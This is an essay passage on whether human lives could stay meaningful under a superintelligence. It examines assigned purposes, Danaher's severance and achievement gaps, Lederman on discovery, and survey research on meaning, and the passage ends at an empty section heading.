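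B's role meets several of Nozick's conditions. It is fairly important, because lasting sadness is a serious matter, and positive, because B helps through what he does. It also draws on courage, endurance and loyalty, which people have good reason to prize. It uses loyalty in the right way, since we value loyal friends for coming when we need them. It uses courage and endurance less well, because A would feel just as relieved if the pledge had been about counting gravel and B had counted it. B's qualities as a mountaineer therefore have little to do with the good he does. The plan clearly fails the last condition, that it be worthwhile apart from giving someone a purpose.

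It also matters whether B asked for this. If he did, A is doing him an odd but generous favour. If he didn't, A is like a man who tells a friend, "I'll be miserable unless you run a marathon." B could refuse only by making A suffer, and most people would call that emotional blackmail.

### A grandmother and a football team

Other cases in the same review are less contrived. Alexander imagines a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Suppose that before she died she asked her grandson to learn the songs she used to sing and teach them to his children. An AI could record every song perfectly, but that is not what she asked for. The role is small but not trivial, and it draws on his gratitude and faithfulness for the reasons people value them. She also made the request because she wanted her family to remember her, not to keep her grandson occupied. The role therefore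 seems to meet all of Nozick's conditions, although it would take up only a small part of his life.

The grandmother's motive matters a lot. Suppose the grandson found a letter in which she admitted that she never cared about the songs and had only been afraid he would be idle. He might still keep his promise out of love for her, and be touched by her concern, but he would probably feel that the task had lost some of its point.

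Alexander suggests that playing in the World Cup, for a community that cares about it, is a more natural version of the pledge. The supporters will be sad if their team loses, much as A will be sad if B stays at home. But they care because they grew up watching the team with their families, not because they decided to care for the players' benefit. They also care about the play itself, and would not be satisfied if a machine delivered the trophy. So the players' skill and courage, unlike B's, are connected with the good they do. It is less clear whether a football match has any point beyond itself, but a beautiful goal and an evening that a whole town shares seem worth having even if the players have plenty of other things to do.

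Sport might not survive in this form, however. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could work out years in advance how much each weightlifter would be able to lift. In Alexander's example, one of the few remaining contenders misses a training session to go to her mother's funeral, so another wins the gold medal. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest could buy the best one. He thinks even defining an unfair advantage would be hard. Suits's definition suggests a partial answer, since players already accept rules against efficient means and could ban engineered bodies too. The rules might become very complicated, and somebody would have to enforce them.

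### Could such a purpose be the meaning of a life?

A person may have many purposes without any of them being the meaning of her life. According to another Goodreads reviewer, Bostrom defines a purpose as the meaning of a person's life if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be encompassing for her, which presumably means that it occupies or shapes much of her life. She must have strong reason to embrace it. That reason must come from a context outside her "mundane existence", or roughly her everyday concerns. Bostrom calls this "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Although the definition refers to the meaning of a person's life, it is an account of meaning in life.

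A devoted golfer could meet the first condition, and perhaps the second, because golf keeps her fit and happy. But those reasons come from her own everyday life, so golf would not be the meaning of her life. A woman who spent her life preserving a village's songs might meet all three, since she would do it for the people who sang before her and those who will sing later. The third condition resembles Nozick's demand that people get beyond the limits of their own lives.

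The definition may still be too broad. Suppose a kidnapper tells a man that he will release a stranger's child only if the man stacks stones for thirty years. The task would fill the man's life, he would have a strong reason to do it, and the reason would lie outside his own concerns. Few people would call stacking stones the meaning of his life, though they might find meaning in his willingness to do it. Bostrom could reply that the man has a reason to comply but no reason to *embrace* the task, since he would rightly wish that nobody had set it. The same reply would exclude B's lifetime of climbing mountains to keep A from being sad, unless B had some other reason to be glad of the arrangement.

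In his review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton points out that this theory does not require people to produce anything good. Metz's theory of meaning in life requires them to orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value, which they could no longer do if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good around us, which he thinks people could do better in his utopia than now. If he is right, people would have less need of artificial purposes. Wolf, who requires active engagement, would disagree that appreciation is enough.

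Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against an increase in pleasure and beauty, which he would need to do to show that the exchange was worth it. The economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias quotes a reviewer who complained that, after a long build-up, the lecturer in the book runs out of time and leaves the question unanswered.

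### Is a created need a pretence?

Alexander writes that Bostrom's solutions start to look "a little gimmicky" when people want to make a positive difference. Hammerton expects that challenges designed by an AI would fully satisfy some people, but that others would still feel "the sting of the purpose problem" and ask what the point was.

The arrangement seems wrong because the need exists only so that B can meet it. The need is not a pretence, since B knows exactly why A will be sad, and the sadness will be real. But B is like a fire brigade that has had no fires for years and sets light to an empty barn to have one to put out. The fire is real, and the firefighters may be very brave, but the village has no reason to thank them, because it would have been no worse off with neither the fire nor the brigade.

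In Bostrom's defence, people already live by many purposes that they have chosen or that depend on convention. Nobody needs to run exactly 42.195 kilometres, but finishing a marathon may be among a person's proudest achievements. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, a person's life gains meaning to the extent that she achieves the aims she freely and competently devotes it to. On that view, it would not matter whether anyone needed her to achieve them. Alexander observes that most people today are not transforming society or making a unique contribution to it either. They are "just sort of getting by", and could go on doing that in utopia.

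A commenter on Astral Codex Ten answered that this only shows that lack of purpose is a problem today as well. The reply also treats two kinds of purpose as one. Money, marriage and the alphabet are conventional, but people did not invent them in order to have something to do. A teacher who helps a child learn to read is meeting a need that depends on convention, but no one would call her work a gimmick. Marathons are a better comparison, but a marathon runner today usually has real needs to meet as well. She may have children to feed or a job in a hospital. Her example shows that a chosen purpose can add meaning to a life that also contains real needs, but it doesn't show whether a life made up almost entirely of chosen purposes could be meaningful.

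Some purposes matter only because the problem is real. A scientist who works on a malaria vaccine wants children to stop dying. If an AI already had a vaccine and hid it so that she could find one herself, it would be doing something terrible, even if the search gave her life meaning. If it gave everyone the vaccine and she then tried to rediscover it without help, she would have an excellent puzzle, but no child's life would depend on her. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, as they might save bottles of rare champagne. That makes sense for puzzles, since much of their value lies in working them out, but nobody should delay a cure so that someone can have the satisfaction of finding it.

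People could avoid the sense of pretence by forgetting that they had created the purpose themselves. Alexander imagines someone who spends a century as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of any other life. The battles would seem to matter enormously. But this is close to Nozick's experience machine, and the player would be wrong about what was at stake.

Bostrom mentions in passing the idea of setting aside zones where utopia does not apply, and Alexander has only praise for it. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could not call on machines to save her, and might die. This real danger would not give her any more reason to climb, but it could give someone else a natural purpose. If her partner saw her fall, he would have to get her out, and neither of them would have planned it. He would be needed only because people had kept better rescuers away, but that is also true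 of some expeditions now.

If a climber changed her mind and screamed for help, it would be hard to justify leaving the machines switched off. Alexander suggests that climbers might agree on a safe word beforehand, and asks whether the law should allow zones without a safe word. He notes that many philosophers have thought politics the most human of activities, and that Bostrom barely discusses it. Questions such as how much danger people may choose, and who may call it off, would arise without anyone inventing them to keep citizens busy. Even if an AI could give them very good advice, citizens might still want to settle these questions themselves.

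## Would a superintelligence take away the meaning people already find?

Many people find meaning without serving anyone's plan, by doing useful work, looking after their families, mastering something difficult or coming to understand a subject. The objections to assigned and artificial purposes do not apply to them, because nobody has to assign or invent these purposes. But a superintelligence could still damage these sources of meaning by being much better than people at most things.

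Kreuder (2022), in *The Real Threat of AI*, describes a world he calls Underwhelming Utopia. Robots come at once to anyone who needs help, science has a complete theory of nature, and AI has already produced every work of art that a person might think of making. Kreuder suggests that people there would lack a sense of purpose, because nothing worth doing would be left for them. That may be true of physics, but it is hard to see how AI could leave friends with nothing worth doing for each other, so some sources of meaning are much more vulnerable than others.

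### Making the world better

The philosopher John Danaher set out the best-known version of the worry in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016). He accepts the end of paid work itself, because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that people can find excellence, community and status elsewhere. But he worries that machines able to take over those jobs could take over much else as well.

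Danaher leans towards an objectivist theory, on which a life is meaningful to the extent that the person living it brings about good states of affairs. In *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, Hauskeller (2017) explains how automation could threaten this kind of meaning. Scientists already rely on algorithms to draw conclusions from very large data sets, and machines might also work out the fairest way to share resources or organise organ donation. If machines did these things better than people, it would be rather pointless for people to continue. People could still contribute through art, games and hobbies, where it is less clear that automation gives better results, but Danaher calls such a life "more impoverished". It would be impoverished because automation had cut the link "between what we do and what happens in the world", which is known as the severance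 problem.

One of Danaher's remedies is for people to merge with machines, for example through brain implants, so that humans would again make the discoveries. Hauskeller doubts that this would help. A person who became a superb calculating device would produce correct answers, but he thinks the knowledge that makes a life meaningful is more than processing information efficiently. Danaher also considers whether actions in a virtual world might be enough for meaning. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) counsels against despair and defends withdrawal into a "ludic life", or life of play. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* (Knell and Rüther, 2024) rejects that solution but shares Danaher's view of the problem.

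Hauskeller's main objection is that meaning cannot depend on solving humanity's most pressing problems, since few people have ever solved one. He is right, but the severance problem affects small contributions too. A bus driver gets several hundred people to work each day, and he would no longer do that if the buses drove themselves.

A better reply is that it matters who does a good thing, even if somebody else would have done it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply to Quentin Smith, who argued that if the universe already contains infinite value, nobody can add to it, because infinity plus any amount is still infinity. The reply is that being the source of something valuable can add meaning to a person's life, whether or not the total changes.

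Suppose a woman cooks supper every evening for a neighbour who cannot leave his flat. If she stopped, a machine would bring him a meal just as good. She is still the person who feeds him, so even on the theory Danaher favours, she brings about a good state of affairs. The link between what a person does and what happens breaks when people have good reason to leave the task to the machine, not merely when the machine could do it.

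Often they would have very good reason. If a robot surgeon lost one patient in a million and a human surgeon lost one in a hundred, a human who insisted on operating could be the source of a good only by endangering her patients. The reply therefore works when a person can help without making anyone worse off, or when the recipient prefers her help. It covers supper and probably much ordinary kindness, but not medicine, engineering or famine relief, which are the contributions people usually admire most.

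The philosopher Harvey Lederman takes this loss seriously in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay of 2025.

Lederman recalls Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which the manager of a robot company promises an end to poverty and drudgery. His engineer replies that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and makes the helper's own life go better, so the end of all needed work would be a real loss. But he denies that it would be a loss overall. He thinks most work is worse than philosophers like to think, and he sees a strange narcissism in regretting the end of disease because it leaves nobody for you to rescue.

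He is surely right about which world to choose. A doctor who has spent her life treating leprosy should be delighted if the disease disappears. But her delight would not replace what the work gave her, and nobody born later could have a life like hers.

### Achievement after AlphaGo

A person can contribute to something good without achieving much. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, give the example of a legal secretary whose only job is to staple papers together. They name four things that affect how great an achievement is:

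1. How valuable the result is, although a result that is neither good nor bad can still count.
2. How much the person did to cause it, as opposed to luck.
3. How much effort, time, attention and stress it cost her.
4. How freely she took it on.

Automation can reduce what people achieve at work even if they keep their jobs. People who assemble a car designed by an algorithm seem to achieve less than engineers who design a car for robots to build, because they supply only the labour and the algorithm does the creative part. Philosophers of technology had already worried about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody deserves the blame. An achievement gap is the reverse, in which something good happens and nobody deserves the praise.

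Machines can also create opportunities for achievement. A surgeon who no longer has to write up her notes may take on harder operations. But this requires harder work that people still do best, and a superintelligence would leave very little of it.

Other philosophers have extended the idea. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) reports that Knell and Rüther think automation also creates "striving gaps", because people lose the process of working towards a result as well as the result, and that Rüther has since written about many kinds of "meaningfulness gaps". Scripter also cites a 2023 survey by Nyholm and Rüther on both work and how AI may change personal relationships.

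Danaher and Nyholm begin with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go player who won 18 world titles. In March 2016 he lost a match 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo, and in November 2019 he retired. He explained that even if he became the best human player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

But he seems to have lost nothing on the list of four to AlphaGo. Danaher and Nyholm regard his victories as neither good nor bad in themselves, but as praiseworthy because they showed excellence. If he had won another title in 2020, he would have won it through his own skill, with great effort and by his own choice, as before. He had lost the possibility of being the best player, human or machine. That mattered enormously to him, but very few people have ever been the best at anything, and players at local clubs have always known that somebody could beat them.

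Chess supports this. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and Lederman says the game has never been more popular. He gives no figures, but people clearly haven't stopped playing. He adds that he knows of nobody who gave up the high jump when aeroplanes arrived, and that the ancient Greeks ran races long after they had tamed the horse.

One of his readers, Jason Polak, was less impressed. He thought computers had spoiled part of chess by turning the world championship into a test of technical preparation, which is why some players have moved to Fischer Random, a version that shuffles the starting position. He also pointed out that people watch the high jump to see a human jump, but care about a painting or an idea for itself and not for how somebody produced it. Lederman answered that people might come to value intellectual work differently.

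Perhaps they will, but Polak has identified the limit of the example. Nobody ever needed a game of chess to end in checkmate. Chess survived because its players had chosen its obstacles for the sake of playing, as Suits's golfers do. A chemist looking for a new antibiotic would be glad to be rid of her obstacles. The history of chess is good evidence that people can go on achieving things in games, sport and music after machines surpass them, but it provides little evidence about achievements that people admire because somebody needed the result.

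### Discovery

Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the "grand prizes of life", and his heroes were the polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there. Only one explorer can be the first to reach a place, and the same is true of ideas, so if machines reach every new idea before people do, people will no longer be able to live a life of discovery.

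Some leading mathematicians take this prospect seriously. Lederman reports that the Fields medalist Terence Tao expected AI to be a "copilot" for working mathematicians within two years, and envisions machines proving thousands of theorems at once.

Only one expedition could be the first to reach the South Pole, whereas mathematicians will never run out of theorems to prove. But there may be far fewer theorems that are both important and within human reach, and a superintelligence would tend to prove those first. Mathematicians could always find a statement that no machine had proved, but proving it might mean as little as being the first to stand on a particular Antarctic rock.

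Lederman himself answers that being first never mattered much. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved a vast number of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, we would not think less of Fleming's life. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

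The example supports his conclusion, but it offers little comfort to a scientist working alongside a superintelligence. The alien kept penicillin to itself, so Fleming still had patients to save. An AI that discovered a drug would presumably share it, so a scientist who later discovered the same drug on her own would save nobody by doing so. She would still have the joy and the understanding, which are two of the three things that make discovery valuable on Lederman's account.

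If a theorem matters partly because people understand it, a machine's proof gives us little of what makes the theorem matter until a mathematician understands it. An AI could explain the proof, but people would still have to see for themselves why it is true and connect it with the rest of the subject. Lederman takes the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh to suggest that mathematics might come to be about human understanding instead of getting answers. Lederman says something similar about philosophy, where even if machines found all the new arguments, people would still have to weigh them and make up their own minds.

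Lederman admits that this does not console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not just to acquire it. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he also has a deeper fear that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He calls his own field a backwater, but he understands enough of what other people are doing to feel part of a joint effort. He doubts that he could feel part of a project he could not follow.

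Most people are already in something like this position with modern physics. Many enjoy reading popular accounts of it, and a patient AI might be a much better guide than any book. But a reader of popular physics is following the work of other people, whose curiosity she shares and whose rivalries she can recognise. Whether she could feel the same about a machine's work would depend on how closely its interests resembled hers. People may well understand more under a superintelligence, but few are likely to feel that they are helping to add to what anyone knows.

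A superintelligence would at least leave the meaning of past discoveries intact. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 digits, calculated by hand, though he made a mistake at the 527th. He spent more years on a table of reciprocals of prime numbers that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman finds this sad. But no machine could have done these calculations when Shanks did them, and later machines did not change that.

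### Living beside something greater

A woman might keep her friends, her chess and her studies and still feel that her life meant less because a far greater being was always there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guy Kahane and Kirk Lougheed have explored similar arguments about God, on which our lives would have less meaning if he existed, even if he were perfectly good. One argument is that we would be like servants to a master or children to a parent, which would violate our independence as adults. Another is that we would lose our privacy, because God would know everything and we couldn't control who learned the most intimate facts about us.

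Michael Tooley has replied that if a lack of privacy took away much of life's meaning, a morally perfect God would avoid knowing everything about us. We could still call God omniscient if we meant that he knew as much as it is morally permissible to know.

An AI could hold back in a similar way by leaving alone some of the cameras, records and conversations it would use to learn about people. But a superintelligence might also be able to work out a person's secrets from what they bought, so it would have to refrain from drawing such conclusions as well as from watching. People would have to trust that it was doing this, unless they could inspect its thoughts.

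Holding back is harder when the aim is to preserve people's independence. A mother might never give her grown daughter an order but follow her everywhere, quietly paying her debts and mending her quarrels. The daughter would make all her own decisions, but none of them would have any consequences. To avoid this, an AI would have to leave people's mistakes uncorrected. That seems right for a failed restaurant or a badly chosen husband, but wrong for a child with meningitis whose parents have misread the symptoms. So a good AI would leave people independent in many things but still step in sometimes.

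T. J. Mawson accepts that God would deprive us of the meaning that comes from being our own boss, but argues that God would make greater kinds of meaning available, so that we would gain overall. Anyone who says the same about AI has to show that it would add meaning, since comfort alone would not make up for losing it. Part of this is easy to show, because many people today are not their own bosses in any sense. A garment worker on a fourteen-hour shift has little say over her day, and she would have far more if machines made the clothes and she shared in the wealth. Danaher says that the end of work could return "authorial control" over our lives. But the garment worker would then depend on an AI that doesn't need her instead of an employer who does, which is safer only if the AI reliably acts in her interest.

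A superintelligence that protected humanity from extinction might also add meaning to people's lives. Samuel Scheffler argues that our lives would have very little meaning left if the human race were about to die out. If he is right, greater confidence that humanity will survive should make what people do now more meaningful, though this depends on how much of it their successors will want to continue.

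In "Amputation of Destiny" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are no longer the main characters of their own story. They live in comfort and freedom, but enormous benevolent Minds run their civilisation. His objection does not depend on the Minds giving orders or spying.

This complaint could be about individual lives or about humanity. A shepherd in fourteenth-century Castile was never a main character in the history of Europe, but he was the main character in his own life, and the Minds would not change that for anyone like him. But humanity as a whole has, until now, been responsible for its own large-scale achievements and failures. If the Minds made all the large-scale decisions, humanity would lose a role that no individual ever had.

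Individuals would feel some of this loss, because people like Lederman find meaning in belonging to the species that does these things. A superintelligence could reduce the loss by leaving large decisions to human beings and advising only when they asked. The loss also depends on whether the superintelligence is someone, since a story needs someone as its main character. A machine with no experiences and no aims apart from ours would be more like an extraordinarily good set of tools than a rival for that role. The Minds in Banks's novels have personalities and make jokes, which makes them better company but also more of a threat to humanity's place as the main character.

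### Love, virtue and rest

Most objectivist theories assume that people gain meaning only by doing something, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers now question this. Attoe (2024) is among those who argue that being loved, as distinct from loving, can give a life some meaning, and Scripter (2025) argues that mere rest can too. Hauskeller had already complained that Danaher made meaning "the prerogative of agents". He replied that when someone writes a wonderful book, his own life may also become more meaningful because he can read it. He finds meaning in swimming in a sea he did not create, and sees no reason why people couldn't also find it in what machines achieve.

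If these philosophers are right, some of the meaning in people's lives would survive any competitor, because it never depended on outperforming anyone. A baby does nothing to earn her parents' adoration. If a man with advanced dementia can no longer contribute or achieve anything, his life may still mean something because his wife loves him. Someone who thinks meaning requires agency could reply that the wife's life gains the meaning, not his. The example doesn't settle the matter, but it isn't obvious that he gains nothing.

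A superintelligence could threaten love only by offering a substitute. An artificial companion that was never tired or distracted might draw people away from their spouses and friends. Nobody would be forcing them to leave, and the people who stayed with one another would lose nothing directly. But someone who wanted human company could be worse off if everyone around her preferred machines. Whether a machine's affection could also give a life meaning depends on whether the machine really cares about anyone, which would be very hard to establish from its behaviour.

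In an interview quoted by Wisdom of Crowds, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Daniel Kokotajlo what he would tell his children their adult lives were for if human work no longer mattered much. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts that superintelligence may come soon, said he had thought about this much less than about his forecasts. He expected people to spend their time on something like a series of video games, but he would still want his children to have wisdom and virtue, which he called "good in themselves, rather than good for getting jobs".

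That answer is sensible, but people need occasions to exercise their virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument from philosophers who doubt the value of immortality: people who could not die could not show courage by risking their lives for others, or find meaning in saving anyone. Something similar would be true of people whom an AI kept perfectly safe. The encyclopedia also mentions the view that Nelson Mandela's life was meaningful because he met injustice and fought it. Nobody could live that kind of life in a just world, but it would be monstrous to preserve injustice so that somebody could oppose it.

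People could also get out of practice at taking moral responsibility. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that machines will reduce people's ability and willingness to act as responsible moral agents, leaving them mainly the recipients of what others do. A family that left every disagreement to an AI mediator might live in peace for years without learning to forgive.

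But many virtues need only other people. Even in a rich and safe world, friends would still be late, brothers would be jealous, and people would have to admit they were wrong. An AI can help someone word an apology, but it cannot feel sorry on their behalf. Lederman makes the related point that no machine can take over the job of becoming oneself, by which he means shaping one's own patience, humour and tastes. So wisdom and virtue would survive, though with less heroism and perhaps more attention to small things.

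Rest is the least threatened source of meaning, since a machine that does everything else can only leave more time for it. Lederman tells of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him time for himself. He quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and spent his time reading philosophy and doing what he pleased. In 2021 he called this way of life "lying flat" in a post that spread widely among overworked young Chinese. For them, rest was partly a way of refusing overwork. It is less clear what rest would mean to someone who had never been tired. A Sunday afternoon is pleasant partly because of the week before it, and a life made up of such afternoons might be pleasant without having much meaning. One of Lederman's readers, four years into retirement, wrote that he fills his days with films, books and video games, doesn't look for meaning, and is happy.

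### What a machine could replace

One way to tell which sources of meaning would survive is to ask what would be lost if a machine did the same thing perfectly. Patients would be just as healthy if a machine invented their vaccine, but a wife who wanted an apology from her husband would not be satisfied if a machine sent it for him. The more an activity's value lies in its result, the more it would shrink as a source of meaning. Large contributions to other people's welfare, being first to discover something, and steering the course of history would all shrink in this way. Friendship, understanding, self-command, play and small services between people who care about one another would last, because their value depends on who takes part.

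Knell and Rüther conclude that a life without paid work would lose particular sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough. Wolf could agree, since a person can engage lovingly with friends or with mathematics whether or not anyone needs her to. An objectivist who measures meaning only by good consequences would have to be much more pessimistic, because very little that people did would make the world better than it would otherwise have been. But he would also have to say that a woman who cooks her neighbour's supper gains almost no meaning from it once a machine could do the same, which seems a good reason to doubt the theory.

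Even if enough meaning survives in general, a particular person may not find it. Scripter makes this point about people who lose their jobs while most of society still works. Commentators often assure them that they can find meaning in sport, family or volunteering instead. Scripter agrees that these are good sources of meaning, possibly better than a job, but argues that a person's commitments grow over many years and become part of who she is, and she cannot transfer them to something else just by deciding to. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", the undertakings that give a person reason to go on living.

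Suppose a man has been a long-distance lorry driver for thirty years and thinks of himself as one, and self-driving lorries quickly replace him. Somebody tells him, correctly, that gardening is worthwhile. He may come to love it, as some people do, but he may also spend the rest of his life thinking of himself as a driver when he can no longer work as one. Scripter allows that some people never complete such a change.

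The driver's grandchildren would have no such difficulty, and they might not see what he had lost. Lederman compares his own feelings with the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The villagers once had separate words for boiled chestnuts, chestnuts dried on a grate, and dried chestnuts that had been seasoned and boiled. Young people there no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in shops. Even the old don't want to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain, but they still grieve for what has gone.

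## What do people in fact accept as meaningful?

Nobody has lived in a world run by a superintelligence, so nobody can report whether life there feels meaningful. But researchers have asked people which lives they consider meaningful, whether meaning comes from God or from themselves, and how they fare when they stop working. The answers are mainly evidence about psychological acceptance. They are also some evidence about warranted acceptance, because philosophers test their theories partly against what people judge on reflection.

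### Judging other people's lives

Philosophers disagree about whether the contented Sisyphus has a meaningful life, and psychologists have put similar cases to people with no philosophical training. *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2021) reports six experiments in which a total of 2,539 participants judged other people's lives, not their own. The experiments tested whether these judgements depended on how interested, engaged and fulfilled a person felt, or on objective facts such as her effect on others.

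In the first two experiments, each made a difference independently of the other. In the next two, participants thought that positive feelings made a life more meaningful even when they came from a senseless activity, such as copying out a dictionary by hand. On this point they were closer to Richard Taylor, who thought the gods' drug made Sisyphus's existence good, than to Wolf. But in the last two experiments, they denied that people engaged in morally bad activities had meaningful lives, however fulfilled those people felt.

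These answers fit none of the simple theories. A subjectivist should call the fulfilled villain's life meaningful, and on Wolf's view the happy copyist gains no meaning from loving a worthless task. If people judged Bostrom's future the same way, they would think a golfer who loved her game had a more meaningful life than one who was bored by it, even though nobody needed either to play. They would see much less meaning in a role in an AI's plan that did harm, even if the person in it was happy.

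*What makes a life meaningful?* (Fuhrer and Cova, 2022) reports one study based on Wolf's theory and a second based on an objection to it by the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. In the first, participants considered lives more meaningful when people were successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals. In the second, the order of events and whether they formed a coherent whole also mattered. Suppose one engineer learns from a bridge that collapsed and goes on to build a fine one, while another builds the fine bridge first and ends her career with the collapse. Their lives contain the same events, but in the first they come in a better order and form a more coherent whole.

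People could still succeed at things and become very good at them in a world with a superintelligence, but they might struggle to find important goals. The finding about order may also help explain why the lorry driver's loss is so hard to make up for. His life might look like a good one if the gardening had come before the thirty years of driving.

In all these experiments, participants judged a stranger's life. Their judgments don't show whether they would agree to live that life themselves, and they might be happy living one they called pointless.

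### How meaningful one's own life feels

Psychologists more often ask people how meaningful they find their own lives. Martela, Ryan and Steger (2018) studied four possible sources of this sense of meaning: autonomy, competence, close relationships, and the feeling that one does good for others. In a survey, each of the four predicted how much meaning people found in life, but a cheerful mood did not once the researchers accounted for the four. When participants recalled particular situations, all four predicted how meaningful the situations had seemed, and so did mood. A third study used diaries to track daily changes. None of this proves that the four make life feel meaningful, since people who already find their lives meaningful may be kinder and work harder.

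A person can pursue an assigned purpose autonomously. In the theory these psychologists use, she acts autonomously if she acts willingly and endorses what she does, even if someone else suggested it. The retired teacher who learned sign language on an AI's advice could therefore have autonomy, and the other three things as well. The townspeople whom an AI recorded without their knowledge would get none of the four from their role, though they might get them all from the rest of their lives.

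Research on purpose is of limited help here because some psychologists define purpose in a way that assumes part of the answer. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Psychology of Purpose* (2018), outside forces can help a purpose to grow, but the motivation to pursue it ultimately comes from within. A conscript who guards a bridge only because he was ordered to would not have a purpose in this sense. A study of people with a purpose would therefore exclude him, and could not show whether people benefit from serving someone else's goal without adopting it.

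Heintzelman, Mohideen and colleagues (2020) asked 406 people what they believed about meaning in life. The participants thought that most people have it but that it takes effort to attain, and they saw technology as partly a challenge to it. If they are right about effort, a life that requires none could be a problem, unless effort chosen for its own sake works just as well. They also thought their own lives were more meaningful than the average person's. That can't be true of people in general, so people may somewhat overstate how meaningful their own lives are.

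### Meaning from God or from oneself

Religious believers are by far the largest group of people who willingly accept a purpose from above. *What Do You Mean, “What Does It All Mean?”* (Speed, Coleman and Langston, 2018) compared them with unbelievers, using about 1,200 Americans' answers to the 2008 General Social Survey. The researchers counted the 115 respondents who did not currently believe in God as atheists.

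People in one survey rated how far they agreed that "Life is only meaningful if you provide the meaning yourself", on a scale from 1 to 5. Atheists averaged 3.95 and believers 3.08. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, marital status, education and income, the gap was 0.57 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a survey of this kind.

Even so, believers as a group did not reject self-made meaning. Their average was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and their answers varied widely. Some who agreed may have meant, as most purpose theorists would, that each person has to take up the purpose God offers. A religious upbringing seemed to matter less than present belief, since people raised without a religion averaged 3.30 and those raised with one averaged 3.16.

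Atheists did not seem much worse off for their view. Both groups strongly disagreed that life serves no purpose, with averages of 1.67 for atheists and 1.53 for believers, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also gave similar answers about whether people can change the course of their lives. With so few atheists, however, the study could have missed a small difference. Speed and colleagues note that the gap on the question about purpose roughly halved when they compared people with similar views about self-made meaning. The gap could still be real, because deciding that meaning is self-made might be part of how some unbelievers come to think that life has no purpose.

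People who think meaning comes from themselves can still look for it elsewhere. Speed and colleagues cite research in which atheists who listed their sources of meaning often named nature, humanity and social causes. Nozick would probably have called this limited transcendence. Speed and colleagues also warn that Americans are unusually individualistic, so unbelievers in other countries may rely less on themselves for meaning.

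The survey included a question closer to strict purpose theory, about whether life is meaningful "only because God exists". Speed and colleagues left it out because it made little sense to put it to atheists, but in other surveys the answers have varied widely. ARK, a social research centre in Northern Ireland, reports that 49% of people there agreed in 1991 and 21% disagreed. It also reports that 34% agreed and 41% disagreed in the Republic of Ireland in 2008, while 14% agreed and 60% disagreed in Britain that year. Among the Irish respondents, 17% of those over 65 agreed strongly, compared with 3% of those under 25.

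So a great many people have accepted that their lives get their meaning from God, apparently without feeling insulted, though Baier thought they should. But the question was about God's existence, not his plan, and some of them may have been thinking of his love or of heaven. It also doesn't follow that they would accept a purpose from a superintelligence. Someone who believes that life is meaningful *only* because God exists should be among the least likely to accept a machine as a substitute.

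### Rich countries and poor ones

The largest survey that bears on the question suggests that people might find less meaning in life if an AI made everyone rich. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used the 2007 Gallup World Poll, which covered more than 140,000 people in 132 countries and included the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. According to *Today*, Sierra Leone, Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan were among the countries with high levels of meaning, and Hong Kong, Japan and France were among those with low levels. The United States did not fit the pattern.

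Oishi and Diener found that religion accounted for part of the difference, since people in poor countries were more religious, even after they controlled for education, individualism and number of children. They think religion connects daily experience with a larger whole and helps people make sense of hardship. People in poor countries also have more urgent things to do. A mother who has to find food for four children by evening may have no doubt that her life has an important purpose, but a superintelligence would remove that kind of need.

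The poll does not establish that wealth destroys meaning, because it was taken at a single time and can't show whether any country lost meaning as it got richer. The researchers hoped to follow countries over the years to find out. A pattern across countries can also be reversed among individuals. Oishi says, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, that Americans who are satisfied with their lives tend to find more meaning in them too. But a research synthesis, *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, reports a correlation of −0.33 between nations' average meaning and average satisfaction, and suggests that religion may be a way of coping with misery. If so, people in a rich and safe world might lose their religion partly because they no longer needed its comfort.

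People in rich countries can usually name sources of meaning other than God. In 2021, the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies an open question about what gives their lives meaning. According to Statista's *What makes life meaningful?*, religion was the fifth most common topic among Americans, and only 1% of French respondents mentioned it. But people tend to answer open questions with what comes to mind first, so a devout woman may answer "my grandchildren" and still believe that God gave them to her to look after.

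### The work people might lose

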